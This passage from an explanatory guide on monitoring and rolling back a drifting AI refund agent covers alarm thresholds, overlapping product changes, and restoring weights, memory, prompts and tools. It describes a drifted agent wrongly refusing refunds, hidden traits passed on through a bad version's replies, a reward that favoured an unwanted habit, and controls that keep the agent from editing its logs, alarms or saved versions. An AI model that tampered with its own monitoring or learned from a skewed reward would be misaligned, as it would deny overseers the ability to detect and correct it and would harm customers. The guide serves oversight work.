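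With less data, the same alarm becomes much less reliable. If auditors checked only 100 refunds a day, an alarm at 2.0 would sound falsely about every 16 days. Running many alarms also makes false alarms more frequent. With 20 independent alarms that each sound falsely every 175 days, the retailer would get a false alarm about every nine days.

Formulas can also underestimate false alarms when extreme values are common. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that false alarms occurred up to five times as often as intended in tests on models for wireless networks. Correcting for this typically lengthened the delay by 22 per cent in one test run.

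Luis and colleagues instead set their alarm levels by simulating 5,000 histories in which nothing had changed. Their alarms sounded for three kinds of finding with one X-ray product and for one kind with the other. They did not adjust for the number of alarms, so some of the alarms that sounded may be due to chance. The retailer can run similar simulations on its own past data.

### When several changes overlap

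User complaints are a poor substitute for such measurements. In August 2025, users reported worse answers from Claude. Three software bugs were responsible, but the first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Anthropic had the same difficulty in spring 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code. This time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to the product around the model:

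- On 4 March, engineers lowered the default amount of reasoning. They reversed this after 34 days.
- On 26 March, they began clearing old reasoning from idle sessions. A bug made the agent keep losing its reasoning for the rest of a session, and they fixed it after 15 days.
- On 16 April, they added an instruction to write briefly. They removed it after four days, when a broader test showed a 3 per cent drop in performance.

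Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like an inconsistent decline. Anthropic's usual tests did not reproduce the problems at first. Engineers identified the harmful instruction by removing lines from the prompt and testing each version. Anthropic now plans gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make the agent less capable.

People made these changes deliberately, so they were not drift from learning. But the refund agent's memory, prompt and tools can change in the same week, and the shop would then have the same problem. It should release such changes separately where it can.

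### Restoring an earlier version

When the alarm sounds, the retailer first has to estimate when the problem began. The last day the sum was zero is a rough estimate. In the example, the sum has grown for eight days, and the estimated new rate is 1.0 + 0.25 + 2.0/8 = 1.5 per cent.

If the change was too gradual for this to work, the operator can test stored versions on the hidden claims. It can start with a version in the middle and halve the remaining range after each test. This finds the first bad version among ten in at most four tests, if the fault persisted once it appeared.

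The operator should restore all parts of the agent together. An old prompt may rely on a tool that no longer exists, and an agent with restored weights may behave badly if it still reads a harmful note.

| Part | What to restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The copy saved before the problem began | Other models trained on the bad version's replies |
| Memory | Notes from before the problem, plus later ones that employees have checked | Copies of harmful notes held by other agents |
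| Prompts | The earlier text, updated with current rules such as the return period | Promises the agent has already made |
| Tools | The earlier code and permissions | Payments and messages already sent |

Rollback can fail, so the shop should practise it on a test copy. In simulations of robots and similar agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that 79.6 per cent of rollbacks succeeded, and that the agents regained only part of their earlier performance.

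### What a rollback leaves behind

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) explains that restoring an agent's message history does not reverse a payment or recover a deleted message. It proposes tracing back to the point where the agent went wrong and listing every lasting action the agent took from then on. The refund shop can do this with its payment records. It should also reopen refund requests the agent refused in the same period, because some customers may still be owed money.

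The shop's partners may have copied harmful notes or trained their own agents on the bad version's replies. If the shop recorded who received what, it can tell them which items to delete, but it can't undo any training another company has already done on them.

Customers' habits may also persist, as users' habits did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. Customers who have learned to complain twice may keep doing so. The restored version would then serve customers who behave differently from those it served before, so its old test results would only partly predict how well it performs.

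### Who decides

The employee on duty should be able to restore a tested version immediately, without proving what went wrong. An unnecessary rollback or a delayed update usually does less harm than leaving a bad version in use. If a full rollback takes time, changing the agent's instructions can limit the harm in the meantime, as it did with GPT-4o. A second person should approve before learning restarts, because the pressure to resume may be strong.

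The agent should have no control over how its drift is detected or undone. In Tayebati and colleagues' system, the agent can propose rules, but it cannot edit the gate, the stored test cases or the record of why each rule was accepted. The refund agent likewise must not be able to change its logs, alarms or saved versions.

Abbas and colleagues argue that operators should not set the limits on harm alone, either, because looser limits make their systems look more acceptable. They suggest involving regulators, independent reviewers or the people affected, and publishing the reasons for each limit. The shop might ask a consumer group to review its limit on wrongful refusals, since those refusals harm customers.

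### Keeping the bad data out

If the shop restores the old version but trains it again on the same data, it may get the same bad version back. It should set aside all conversations since the problem began, not just those since the alarm. For the larger retailer, that is eight days of conversations, including 3,200 refunds.

The customers' messages are still useful. The restored agent can handle copies of those claims while auditors supply the right decisions, and the shop can add some of the claims to its hidden tests. The shop should not train on the bad version's replies, even correct ones, because they could pass on the hidden traits described earlier.

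Removing data is not enough if the reward still favours the wrong behaviour. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction against it in its coding tool. So the refund shop should also check any training already running, and any reward model or memory summary built from the bad data.

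The shop needs records that go back far enough to investigate and remove a bad lesson. Luis and colleagues could not analyse two of their three types of monitoring data from one hospital trust because the system had kept the raw data for only 30 days. The refund agent in the earlier example drifted over ten weeks, which is longer than 30 days of records would cover. If privacy rules prevent the shop from keeping full conversations that long, it can keep the decisions, version numbers and identifiers of the notes used.

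Before learning resumes, the shop should train a trial update from the restored version and check whether the fault returns. It can also make the alarm more sensitive by starting the sum at half the alarm level instead of zero. In the textbook's example, this cuts the average time to detect a renewed problem from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 days to 430.
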